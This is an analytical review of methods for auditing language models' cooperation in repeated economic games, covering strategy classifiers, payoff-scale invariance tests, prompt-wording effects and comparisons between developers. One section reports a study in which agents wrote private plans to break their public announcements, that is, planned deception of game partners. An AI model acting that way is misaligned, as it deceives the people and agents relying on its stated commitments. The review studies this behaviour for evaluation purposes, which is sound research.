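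Some models also use more than the last round. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99.1 per cent of the time when the prompt displayed one past round and 23.4 per cent when it displayed ten. A memory-one player would have ignored the extra nine. Five of the other six models cooperated 100 per cent of the time with either length. This doesn't show that they are memory-one players, because a longer record of unbroken cooperation gave them nothing new to respond to.

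### Training a classifier on synthetic play

Huynh and colleagues trained software to recognise the rules in existing logs, rather than designing opponents to separate them. They generated games with programs that followed the four memory-one rules, some without errors and some with random errors in 5 per cent of moves, then trained several classifiers to identify the rule behind each sequence. Logistic regression adds up weighted evidence from each round, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the rounds in order and carries information forward. All three did well on error-free play, and the LSTM did best on play with 5 per cent errors, at about 94 per cent accuracy.

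The researchers applied the LSTM to FAIRGAME logs and kept the games in which it gave one rule a probability above 0.9 for both players. They report these shares for the player called Agent 1.

| Model | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Always cooperate 31.7%, win-stay-lose-shift 29.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Win-stay-lose-shift 46.5% |
| Mistral Large | Tit-for-tat 29.9%, always cooperate 26.1%, win-stay-lose-shift 24.3%, always defect 19.7% |
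| GPT-4o | Win-stay-lose-shift 34.1%, always cooperate 26.4%, always defect 10.2% |

The 0.9 filter can let through a player that follows none of the four rules, because the classifier's four probabilities have to add up to 1 for every player. The 94 per cent accuracy was measured on synthetic players that did follow one of the rules, so an auditor can't use it to judge how often the labels are right for a language model.

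Games that fit several rules cause a further problem. Constant mutual cooperation fits always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, so a well-calibrated classifier would give each rule a third, and the filter would discard the game. The shares would then leave out some of the most cooperative play. If such a game passed the filter, Huynh and colleagues' procedure would count it once for each rule. Suppose a model and its partner both cooperated throughout in 58 per cent of games and both defected throughout in the rest. The model would score about 27 per cent on each of those three rules and 19 per cent on always defect. A model that never responds to its partner could therefore have a profile close to that of Mistral Large, which the researchers call the most balanced.

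The paper also contradicts itself. Its conclusion describes Llama as often defaulting to the always-defect strategy, but in the results Llama has the highest share of win-stay-lose-shift. The main text ranks Vietnamese among the languages with the most constant defection, but the appendix associates it with the most unconditional cooperation and English with the most constant defection. These profiles are not reliable enough to guide the choice of a model.

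### Why the later paper reports a resemblance

In their 2026 paper, Han and colleagues check each player's ten moves against the four rules before using the LSTM classifier, whose label they no longer treat as the model's strategy. The check allows no errors, and they record whether exactly one rule fits, several fit or none does. If exactly one fits, the LSTM's label can't replace it. If several fit, the LSTM is used to choose among them, and if none does, its label is used alone.

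Most games did not match any of the four rules exactly. This was true of 94.6 per cent of the games labelled tit-for-tat and 97.1 per cent of those labelled win-stay-lose-shift. Labels for the unconditional rules had firmer support: 23.6 per cent of the games labelled always-cooperate and 35.6 per cent of those labelled always-defect matched that rule exactly and matched no other. A rising share of tit-for-tat labels therefore means that more games somewhat resembled tit-for-tat, though hardly any followed it exactly.

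The researchers also tested the classifier on games with more errors than it had seen in training. Accuracy was 98.5 per cent on new games with the training levels of noise, 93.6 per cent with errors in a tenth of moves, and 81.1 per cent with errors in a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano departed from the nearest rule in about two rounds out of ten. At that rate, roughly one label in five would be wrong even if the models were following one of the four rules with occasional slips.

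Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, found that people also seldom applied a strategy consistently, though their play resembled tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. Requiring an exact match to a strategy is therefore a demanding test, and a player who fails it is not necessarily acting at random.

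The four probabilities can describe play without forcing it under a label. Han and colleagues combine them into measures that include these two, where *p*(CD) is the probability of cooperating after CD:

reciprocity = [*p*(CC) + *p*(DC) − *p*(CD) − *p*(DD)] / 2

persistence = [*p*(CC) + *p*(CD) − *p*(DC) − *p*(DD)] / 2

Reciprocity measures how much a player's next move depends on its partner's last move, and persistence measures how much it depends on the player's own last move. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on persistence. All five models scored higher on persistence than on reciprocity. Part of this difference may come from pooling games with different personas. Qwen3 cooperated far more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one, so in the pooled games Qwen3's last move would predict its next one even if it ignored the history under both personas. An auditor should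 calculate these measures separately for each persona before concluding that a model's past moves influence its next one.

### How closely choices follow payoffs

An auditor can also skip the named rules and measure how strongly a player's choices depend on payoffs. In the quantal response model, a player picks better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing option *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(λ·U(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ·U(*b*))

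where U is the expected payoff and the sum runs over every available option *b*. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random. As λ grows, it picks the best option almost every time.

In a single round with the usual payoffs, a model that thinks its partner will cooperate half the time can expect to earn 1.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, a difference of 1.5. If the model cooperates 20 per cent of the time, the odds in favour of defection are 4 to 1, so λ is ln 4 / 1.5, or 0.92. If the auditor had written the payoffs in cents instead of dollars, the same play would give a λ of 0.0092. Values of λ from two audits are therefore comparable only if the payoffs are in the same units, or if each audit multiplies λ by a standard payoff gap.

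The estimate also depends on what the auditor assumes about the model's expectations. In a quantal response equilibrium, players correctly anticipate each other's mistakes. If both cooperate 20 per cent of the time, the gap in expected payoff between the two options shrinks to 1.2 and λ becomes 1.16, although the moves are the same. In a repeated game, the auditor must make an assumption about how the partner will respond later, because the payoff from defecting now depends on that response.

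The data can't always identify λ. If the options have equal expected payoffs, every value of λ fits equally well, and if the model always takes the better option, the estimate goes to infinity. If a model cooperates more than half the time in a one-round dilemma, only a negative λ fits, because defection always pays more. A negative λ would mean that the model prefers to earn less, but it is more plausible that the model is weighing something besides its own payoff.

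When the player is a language model, the fitted λ also depends on the temperature, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows. A model that must answer with a single token gives each possible token a score, divides the scores by the temperature, and turns them into probabilities with the same exponential formula. Its choices therefore reveal only the ratio of the payoffs' effect on the scores to the temperature. Halving the temperature doubles the fitted λ without changing anything inside the model. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem with open models by reading the scores directly.

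They also used choices between investments to test whether the scores behave like stable preferences. Moving an option to a different place in the list could change how highly a model valued it. Adding a third option that was worse in every respect could change how strongly the model preferred one of the first two over the other. The exponential formula can't produce this second effect, because it makes the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on those two options.

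### Fitting a concern for others

If a model gives up payoff to cooperate, the auditor can fit a utility function that includes the other player's result. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used one that economists had already fitted to 112 people. It combines the expected values of four things:

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy − α × the other player's lead − β × own lead

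A lead is the amount by which one player's payoff exceeds the other's, and counts as zero for a player who is behind. The weight α measures envy, β measures guilt at being ahead, and κ measures a Kantian concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. When a player is ahead, β is equivalent to the weight that player puts on the other's payoff. Lu and colleagues then put the utilities into the exponential formula, but they divide by their noise parameter, which they also call λ, so a higher value means noisier play, the reverse of the usual convention.

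GPT-4o played 18 games in each of 50 sessions. The games were sequential prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games with varying payoffs. The researchers also asked the model to predict the other player's moves.

| | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Guilt (β) | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Noise | 1.77 | 7.19 |

The guilt estimate has a standard error of only 0.014, but quite different strategies could produce nearly the same moves at a given decision. In one version of the dilemma, the first player has cooperated, and the second can cooperate, for 45 points each, or defect and get 90 while the first gets 10. With the small Kantian term left out, defecting is worth 90 − 80β, where β is the guilt weight, so the second player should cooperate if β is above 0.56. In another version, mutual cooperation pays 75 each and the threshold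 falls to 0.19. GPT-4o cooperated at this point in at least 90 per cent of sessions in every version. Any guilt weight comfortably above 0.56 would explain that almost equally well, and so would a rule such as "return cooperation", which ignores the payoffs.

Economists say that a parameter is not identified when different values fit the data equally well. Here the exact estimate depends heavily on the assumed formula and on a few exceptions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, describing their estimates as "pseudo-true values" that summarise play within the assumed model, not as GPT-4o's actual preferences. Their model also assumes that GPT-4o's stated expectations guided its choices. But GPT-4o cooperated 97 per cent of the time when moving first, while predicting that only 53 per cent of others would, and neither figure changed much with the payoffs.

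*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a shorter proposal by three of the same researchers, Chen, Hansen and Lu, cites an earlier version of the study and gives GPT-4o's envy as 0.18 and its guilt as 0.67. By those figures GPT-4o is about as envious as people, while in the February 2026 version its envy is less than a quarter of theirs. Chen and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for the method. A fitted utility function predicts choices under payoffs the model has never faced, which a cooperation rate can't do. They also recognise that a few parameters can summarise almost any set of choices, so the predictions have to be tested on new games. For GPT-4o, a useful test would offer a much larger reward for defecting. A player with a guilt weight of 0.61 should defect once the reward is large enough, while one that simply returns cooperation should not.

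### What written reasoning adds

An auditor can't tell from moves alone whether a model planned a betrayal or changed its mind. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tried to separate the two by asking agents for a private plan, then a public announcement, then a move. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. When all the agents in a group used the same model, the share of announcements they broke depended heavily on the game.

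| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |

The paper's conclusion gives a range of 0 to 98.6 per cent "for the same model", but no single model spans that range. The finding that a model's honesty varies greatly between games still holds.

Where agents broke their announcements most often, they had written the deviation into their private plan in more than 90 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where one player must volunteer to pay a cost or everyone loses. Only 4.5 per cent of its broken announcements in that game followed a written plan to break them. An auditor can therefore use the private plans to distinguish deviations that an agent planned in writing from those it did not, which look the same in a log of announcements and moves.

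The agents' plans are weaker evidence of what caused the moves. The prompt for each agent's final choice included its plan, so the agent might have followed the plan simply because it was there. Shi and colleagues themselves call the premeditation self-reported. A stronger test would hide the plan at the last step in some games and replace it with a different one in others, to see whether the move changes.

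Breaking an announcement also doesn't necessarily harm anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each to order the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke almost all their announcements. GPT-5.2 ordered expensive meals and earned 2 points a round. Llama announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones and earned 2.99, close to the 3 points each player would get if everyone ordered cheap meals. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played in the same group, both ordered the expensive meal in every round. At first they announced cheap orders, but by round three they were announcing expensive ones. Their honesty improved greatly while their moves and payoffs stayed the same, so an auditor who collects statements also needs to record the moves that go with them.

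Asking a model for its reasons can also change the behavior the auditor is trying to measure. GPT-4 began taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes once Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's next move. Audits that ask for a plan should therefore include a comparison group in which the model only chooses its moves.

### Whether "intention" is the right word

There is a reasonable case for calling a strategy a "behavioural intention", as Huynh and colleagues do. People attribute intentions to each other partly to predict what they will do in new situations, and knowing a player's strategy allows the same kind of prediction. For example, a tit-for-tat player that has only ever cooperated would still retaliate if its partner defected. Shi and colleagues' agents also wrote plans before they moved, and people often use a prior plan to tell a deliberate act from an impulsive one.

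An intention normally includes a purpose, and one strategy can serve several purposes. A seller might play tit-for-tat to protect itself from a dishonest supplier or to punish a rival for undercutting a cartel price. A language model might also produce the same moves by continuing a familiar pattern in the text, without either aim. Huynh and colleagues' classifier therefore can't show why the models act as they do, although they present it as a way to find out. On ten-round games, it often can't establish which strategy produced the moves either.

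An auditor can reasonably call a rule a model's strategy if it keeps predicting the model's moves against opponents chosen to distinguish that rule from the alternatives. Attributing an intention to the model would require evidence that it pursues an end by different means. For example, if a model responds to defection by defecting, an auditor could remove that option and let the model fine the other player instead. If the model switched to the fine, that would be some evidence that it was trying to punish.

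## Changing the units, language and wording of a game

An invariance test checks whether a model plays the same way when only something irrelevant to the game changes. If a model cooperates in 80 per cent of rounds when the payoffs are in dollars and 30 per cent when the same payoffs are in cents, neither rate describes how it treats its partners. It is hard to find a change that is certainly irrelevant, because a new story or persona may give a model a real reason to play differently. According to game theory, however, one change should have no effect.

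### Why units should not matter

Multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same positive number *s* doesn't change how a player ranks its options by expected payoff. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who thinks its partner will cooperate with probability *q* expects 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) from defecting, so defecting is ahead by 1 + *q*. Multiplying the payoffs by *s* makes the gap *s*(1 + *q*), which is still positive.

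The same reasoning applies to any two options in any game, so a player's best reply to each belief about its partner doesn't change, and neither do the Nash equilibria. In repeated games, the multiplication also scales the total over all rounds by *s*, so the continuation probability at which cooperation becomes worthwhile against an unforgiving partner is one half whether the payoffs are in cents or in thousands of dollars.

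Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number should therefore not change play at all, provided that the agent cares only about the stated payoffs and doesn't react to how the numbers look. Suppose an agent also values following its persona at a fixed 3 points. Defecting gains it only 1 or 2 points in the usual table, so it cooperates. With payoffs ten times as large, defecting gains 10 or 20 points, so it defects. This agent fails the test even though its preferences are consistent. An agent that weighs its partner's payoff against its own would pass, because both payoffs grow by the same factor. With the envy and guilt weights that Lu and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o, for example, the best move is the same at every scale.

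### One dilemma at ten scales

Han and colleagues ran this test on FAIRGAME's standard prisoner's dilemma, where the penalties are 0, 2, 6 and 10. They multiplied the penalties by ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000, so the largest penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000. Five commercial models each played a copy of themselves for ten announced rounds. The games covered five languages (English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic) and all four pairings of a cooperative and a selfish persona. Ten repeats of each combination produced 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

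The table shows cooperation rates in per cent at six of the ten scales. The last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest rates across all ten scales.

| Model | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 64.4 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 87.2 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
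| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 47.6 | 45.5 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

A model that ignored scale would still show some range because its rate would vary by chance, so the researchers shuffled the scale labels among whole games 2,000 times. The shuffled data matched Claude's range about four times and never matched any other model's, so all five models failed the test.

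GPT and Grok failed by cooperating more at large payoffs than at the smallest, and Gemini and Qwen by cooperating less. Averaging the five models cancels much of this movement and leaves a range of 15.4 points, smaller than the ranges of three of the individual models.

Random error doesn't explain the pattern. A player who responds to payoffs with some randomness should move towards 50 per cent cooperation as the payoffs shrink towards zero, but at the smallest scale Grok cooperated 27 per cent of the time and Gemini 79 per cent. Retaliation wasn't necessary for the effect either. Grok's cooperation already varied by 76 percentage points between scales on the opening move, when neither player had anything to retaliate against.

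Han and colleagues also divided the variation among the 250 averages by model, language and payoff scale into its sources. Differences between models accounted for 45.4 per cent of it, a scale effect common to all models for 5.8 per cent, and scale effects specific to each model for 17.9 per cent. The common effect came largely from Grok; without Grok it fell to 0.9 per cent and was no longer significant, though the behaviour of each of the other four models still changed with scale. An auditor therefore can't apply one correction for payoff size to every model.

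Much of the change occurred at the small scales. Between multipliers of 1 and 1,000, Qwen's rate varied by 3 points, Claude's by 5, Gemini's by 9 and GPT's by 10, but Grok's varied by 26.

### When a selfish persona cooperates more

The scale of the payoffs also changed how much the personas affected cooperation. The next table shows how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish.

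| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

At the two scales where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish persona than under the cooperative one. Averaging across the personas can hide this difference. Claude's overall cooperation rate rose by less than 5 percentage points between the multipliers 0.01 and 1, but the rate rose from about 30 to 54 per cent under the cooperative persona and fell from about 51 to 36 per cent under the selfish one.

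A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cooperated far more under the cooperative persona at every scale, so the reversal is common in this experiment but not universal. The researchers put this model in the supplement because its provider had marked the version provisional. The ambiguity of "cooperative" in the interrogation story could explain Qwen's and Grok's results. It doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini 3.5 switched between the multipliers 0.1 and 0.25, since the story was the same at both.

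The researchers suggest several causes, including that fixed parts of the prompt have more influence when the numbers are small and that fractional payoffs are unfamiliar. A small check on Gemini 3.5 suggests that number formatting alone doesn't explain the effect. Printing a third decimal place changed the model's cooperation by about 1 point, while raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 in the same format changed it by 9.6 points.

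### How far the result extends

The contradiction between penalties and rewards in the Arabic and Chinese prompts is the same at all ten scales, so it alone can't cause changes between scales, though models may resolve it differently when the numbers are larger. The English prompts don't have this contradiction, and they gave the widest range for four of the five models, reaching 85.5 points for Grok.

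The fault does more damage to comparisons between languages. In the three languages with a consistent instruction, GPT cooperated at the original payoffs 86 per cent of the time in English, 55 per cent in French and 50 per cent in Vietnamese. Each figure comes from 40 games, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between English and the other two. But with only one translation per language, nobody can tell whether the models responded to the language or to the translator's choice of words. Testing several independent translations into each language would separate these two effects.

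Self-play is another limitation because a change of scale affects both copies of the model, and each then reacts to the other's altered moves. All the games also used the same crime story and gave every player a persona, so the results don't show how scale affects a model given neither.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found no such effect in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They had models reason before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and told them how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own. Multiplying the payoffs by 3 and by 10 made no qualitative difference to the behavior of five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kundu and colleagues didn't test multipliers below 1, where Han and colleagues found the largest shifts. With only ten samples per setting,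 the experiment would also miss moderate shifts.

Kundu and colleagues also tested a change that should affect play. They raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 and left the payoff for mutual defection at 1. By their calculation, a player who treats similarity as the chance that its partner makes the same switch should now cooperate from 20 per cent similarity instead of 50. Three models began cooperating at lower similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, so it passed the rescaling test only because it did not respond to the payoffs at all. An invariance test needs a companion test of this kind, because a model that ignores the game will pass the invariance test.

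### Real stakes and printed numbers

Stakes affect people too, but usually modestly. Han and colleagues summarise experiments in which contributions to public goods barely changed with the stakes, while dictators and ultimatum proposers gave slightly smaller shares as the sums grew. These results are consistent with the invariance argument, which concerns utilities rather than money, because a thousand times more money need not be worth a thousand times as much to the person who receives it. A model receives nothing whatever the stakes, and no human participant would care about the difference between a penalty of 0.02 and one of 0.2.

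The most direct comparison uses an experiment from northeast India, where Andersen and colleagues had villagers play the ultimatum game with sums ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected fewer low offers. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) put ten models in the proposer's role and added a stake of 200,000 rupees and a dictator game. It collected 150 replies for each combination of game, stake and starting wealth.

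Only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily lowered the share it offered as the stakes rose, and it offered 2 per cent on average, against 19 per cent for the villagers. The other nine models' offers rose and fell or stayed roughly flat, with averages from 4 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 45 per cent for GPT-5.1. Like the prisoner's dilemma results, these show no common response to stakes.

Five of the ten models gave more in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, although the other player could punish a low offer only in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues take this as a failure of strategic reasoning. The prompts may be partly responsible, because the ultimatum version includes a long argument that a money-minded responder should accept any positive offer. The study also contains an unplanned invariance test. Every prompt began with an instruction to respond as if human, and one version repeated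 the instruction near the end. Seven of the ten models offered more when it was repeated, although the repetition added no information.

### The story around the payoffs

Heydari and Lore (2024) did the early work on stories. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, they gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 four one-round games inside five stories and told the models to maximise their own benefit. They concluded that GPT-3.5 mostly followed the story, GPT-4 gave priority to the structure of the game, and LLaMa-2 used both.

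Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, later read the cooperation rates for two of those stories off the published charts. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated 0 per cent of the time in a meeting between chief executives and 98.7 per cent of the time between friends seeking a compromise. LLaMa-2's rate rose from 3.3 to 91.3 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4 could ignore the context. GPT-3.5's rate changed least, from 8.7 to 32.3 per cent, but it cooperated only 19 per cent of the time in a business version of a game where cooperation was in its own interest. It looked stable partly because its choices depended little on the payoffs.

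A change of units is more clearly irrelevant than a story about friends, because friends usually care how the other fares, and "seeking a compromise" practically states a goal. People respond to such cues too. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which how much people cooperated in the same dilemma depended on whether its name suggested a community or a market.

Layout is a better test because it carries no such meaning. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, gave models a strategic, payoff-maximising persona, written either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list. In ten-round self-play, GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing the layout of the game's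 history usually moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by less than 10 points. The same change in presentation can therefore have a large effect on one model and little on another. Similarly, in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's corrected results, rewording changed GPT-4o-mini's bluffing but not Claude Haiku's.

Ye and colleagues also found that moral language raised cooperation. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints a moral prompt beside a neutral one. The neutral version offers "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the moral version lets the model cooperate fairly or "exploit the other person for personal gain". Only the neutral version names the game as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which shows how hard it is to change just one thing. A model that recognises the name may recall the textbook answer, a problem that Heydari and Lore had already pointed out. An auditor would need a third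 version, with neutral wording and no name for the game, to isolate the effect of the moral words.

Changing a game's story does not always change how a model plays. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a Llama model contributed an average of 93.5 per cent of its endowment in a public goods game and 94.0 per cent when the game was retold as a community project. However, the retold version was run only once, and the model was already contributing nearly everything in the original.

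### No disposition, or one that depends on context?

A model that fails the test may have no stable disposition, so that its cooperation rate varies from prompt to prompt. It may also have a stable disposition that depends on context, as a person may be generous with friends and tough with suppliers.

Repeating the same test can't establish that a model has a disposition. When Han and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 again at four scales, its cooperation rates differed from the first run by at most 3.8 percentage points, but this only shows that the same prompts give the same results. A disposition should also allow an auditor to predict play in untested conditions. Grok's results did not allow this. It cooperated about 87 per cent of the time at multipliers of 10 and 1,000, so an auditor would have expected a similar rate at 100, but it cooperated 65 per cent of the time.

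Other evidence favours the second reading, at least for some models. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 490 prisoner's dilemmas as stories about risks from AI, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the action that was best for both sides combined in 98 per cent of them, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2 per cent. Each model's choice therefore varied little between stories, which supports a claim about a disposition, but only for stories of this kind, all of which GPT-5.1 generated from one template.

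Whether a model has a disposition towards its partners therefore has to be judged separately for each model, and the answer depends on what was changed. A buyer can predict the behaviour of a model that cooperates with friends and defects in business, because the buyer can tell which situation applies. But it makes little sense to attribute a disposition towards partners to a model that cooperates when its persona is written as a paragraph and defects when it is written as a list.

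Ye and colleagues build this distinction into a reporting card. Auditors state their claim, decide in advance which changes are relevant to it, and then label the result robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. They should also decide beforehand how large a shift counts as a failure, say 10 points, and run enough games to detect it. Otherwise, readers could mistake a small audit's failure to find a difference for evidence of invariance.

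If play depends on a relevant context, the audit should give a separate rate for each context and no overall figure. GPT-4's entry would read 0 per cent in business and 99 per cent among friends, because the average of about 50 per cent is far from both. If play depends on units or layout, the audit should report the exact prompts and the lowest and highest rates across the versions tested, and shouldn't rank the model against others whose ranges overlap with its own. A firm that still wants to use such a model can settle on one prompt and audit the model with it, but the result is no longer valid once someone edits the prompt.

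## Differences between developers, model generations and reasoning modes

A firm that keeps its prompt fixed can still end up with a different agent when a developer replaces the model behind it. Affonso's April 2026 audit used one set of prompts to compare 25 models from seven developers: eight from OpenAI, six each from Anthropic and Google, two from DeepSeek, and one each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The models made 826,990 decisions in 51,906 trials of 38 games, where a trial is one complete game, usually of ten rounds. The audit cost $1,950.

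The prompts stated the number of rounds and listed all earlier moves. Neutral letters stood for the options, and the program randomised both the letters and their order. No model had a persona. Affonso registered variations in story, goal and personality but did not run them at scale, so all the results come from one wording.

### A narrow spread and a wide one

Affonso uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to measure how much the models differ. It was 0.06 for coordination, where models matched their partners in 62 to 85 per cent of rounds, and 0.11 for strategic depth, which covers games such as guessing two thirds of the average guess. Cooperation rates ran from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and the same calculation on the published rates gives about 0.52.

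| Model | Cooperation rate | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
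| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Part of the contrast between coordination and cooperation comes from the scales. In a two-option game, a player choosing at random matches its partner half the time, so coordination scores effectively start near 50 per cent instead of zero. The best coordinator was about 35 points above that level and the worst about 12. Models therefore differ more in coordination than a coefficient of 0.06 suggests, though still much less than in cooperation.

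The cooperation rate is an average over ten games, although one of the paper's charts labels it a prisoner's dilemma rate. In one of the four prisoner's dilemmas, a lone defector gets 7 and mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so players who took turns defecting would get more than players who always cooperated.

A model's cooperation rate is also a poor predictor of related traits. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in only a fifth of decisions but scored 0.59 in the trust games, above the Anthropic average of 0.57. When models bargained with each other, their demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the pot. More cooperative models did not demand less, so a buyer can't assume that a cooperative model will be a soft negotiator.

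### Who the models played

In the audit, sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and scripted opponents, five times for each combination. Nine frontier models, which cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial, played only the scripted opponents, once for each combination. They contributed 3,937 trials, less than 8 per cent of the total. Because the two groups faced different sets of opponents, differences in their results may partly reflect the opponents rather than the models.

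This affects the gap in cooperation between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Affonso takes as a sign that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. Opus's partners had cooperated in 72 per cent of the preceding rounds, and Haiku's in 50 per cent. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded to cooperation and defection at its own usual rates, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time after the first round. Opus cooperated 68 per cent of the time, so the gap would shrink from 32 points to 17. This adjustment may go too far, because scripts such as tit-for-tat cooperate more with a player that cooperates, so Opus's own play caused some of its partners' cooperation.

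Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Grouping the 25 cooperation rates by developer accounts for about 40 per cent of their variance, but seven arbitrary groups of the same sizes would account for about 25 per cent on average. Grouping them by part of the audit accounts for 36 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for an arbitrary split. The two groupings overlap because Anthropic made four of the nine frontier models, so the data can't fully separate their effects.

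The fairest comparison between developers uses only the nine frontier models, which faced the same scripts. Anthropic's four models cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.2 and 35.7 per cent for Google's two and 53.7, 48.4 and 23.0 per cent for OpenAI's three. Each rate has a margin of error of 6 to 10 points, so Anthropic's lead is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic doesn't lead among cheaper models, where its Haiku cooperated less than Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash in the same part of the audit.

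Affonso compared the vocabulary of 41,520 written explanations that models gave for their moves. Anthropic's models formed a tight cluster, while OpenAI's were scattered. But models that explain their moves similarly can still play differently. Within the Anthropic cluster, Haiku had a cooperation rate of 40 per cent and Opus had a rate of 71 per cent.

### Drift between versions

According to Affonso, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over four generations of OpenAI models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over four generations of Google models. The OpenAI series consists of GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, in that order, so some of its steps are changes of size within one generation. Cooperation still fell sharply among models of the same size, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 per cent for the Mini models and from 15.1 to 1.5 per cent for the Nano models.

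OpenAI's larger models did not show the same decline in cooperation as its small ones. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent, and the margins of error for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 overlap. Part of the decline among the small models may come from OpenAI's switch to small models that reason, rather than from drift. Affonso lists GPT-5 Mini as a model without a thinking mode, but in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's benchmark it often used up its whole reply on hidden reasoning.

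The paper warns that a firm moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. That can't be right, because GPT-4o Mini already defected about half the time. The figure of 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's. The defection rate about doubled, from 49.7 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 98.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, and was 93.7 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. A ratio of cooperation rates becomes very large when the smaller rate is near zero. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated one percentage point less often, the ratio would have been about 100.

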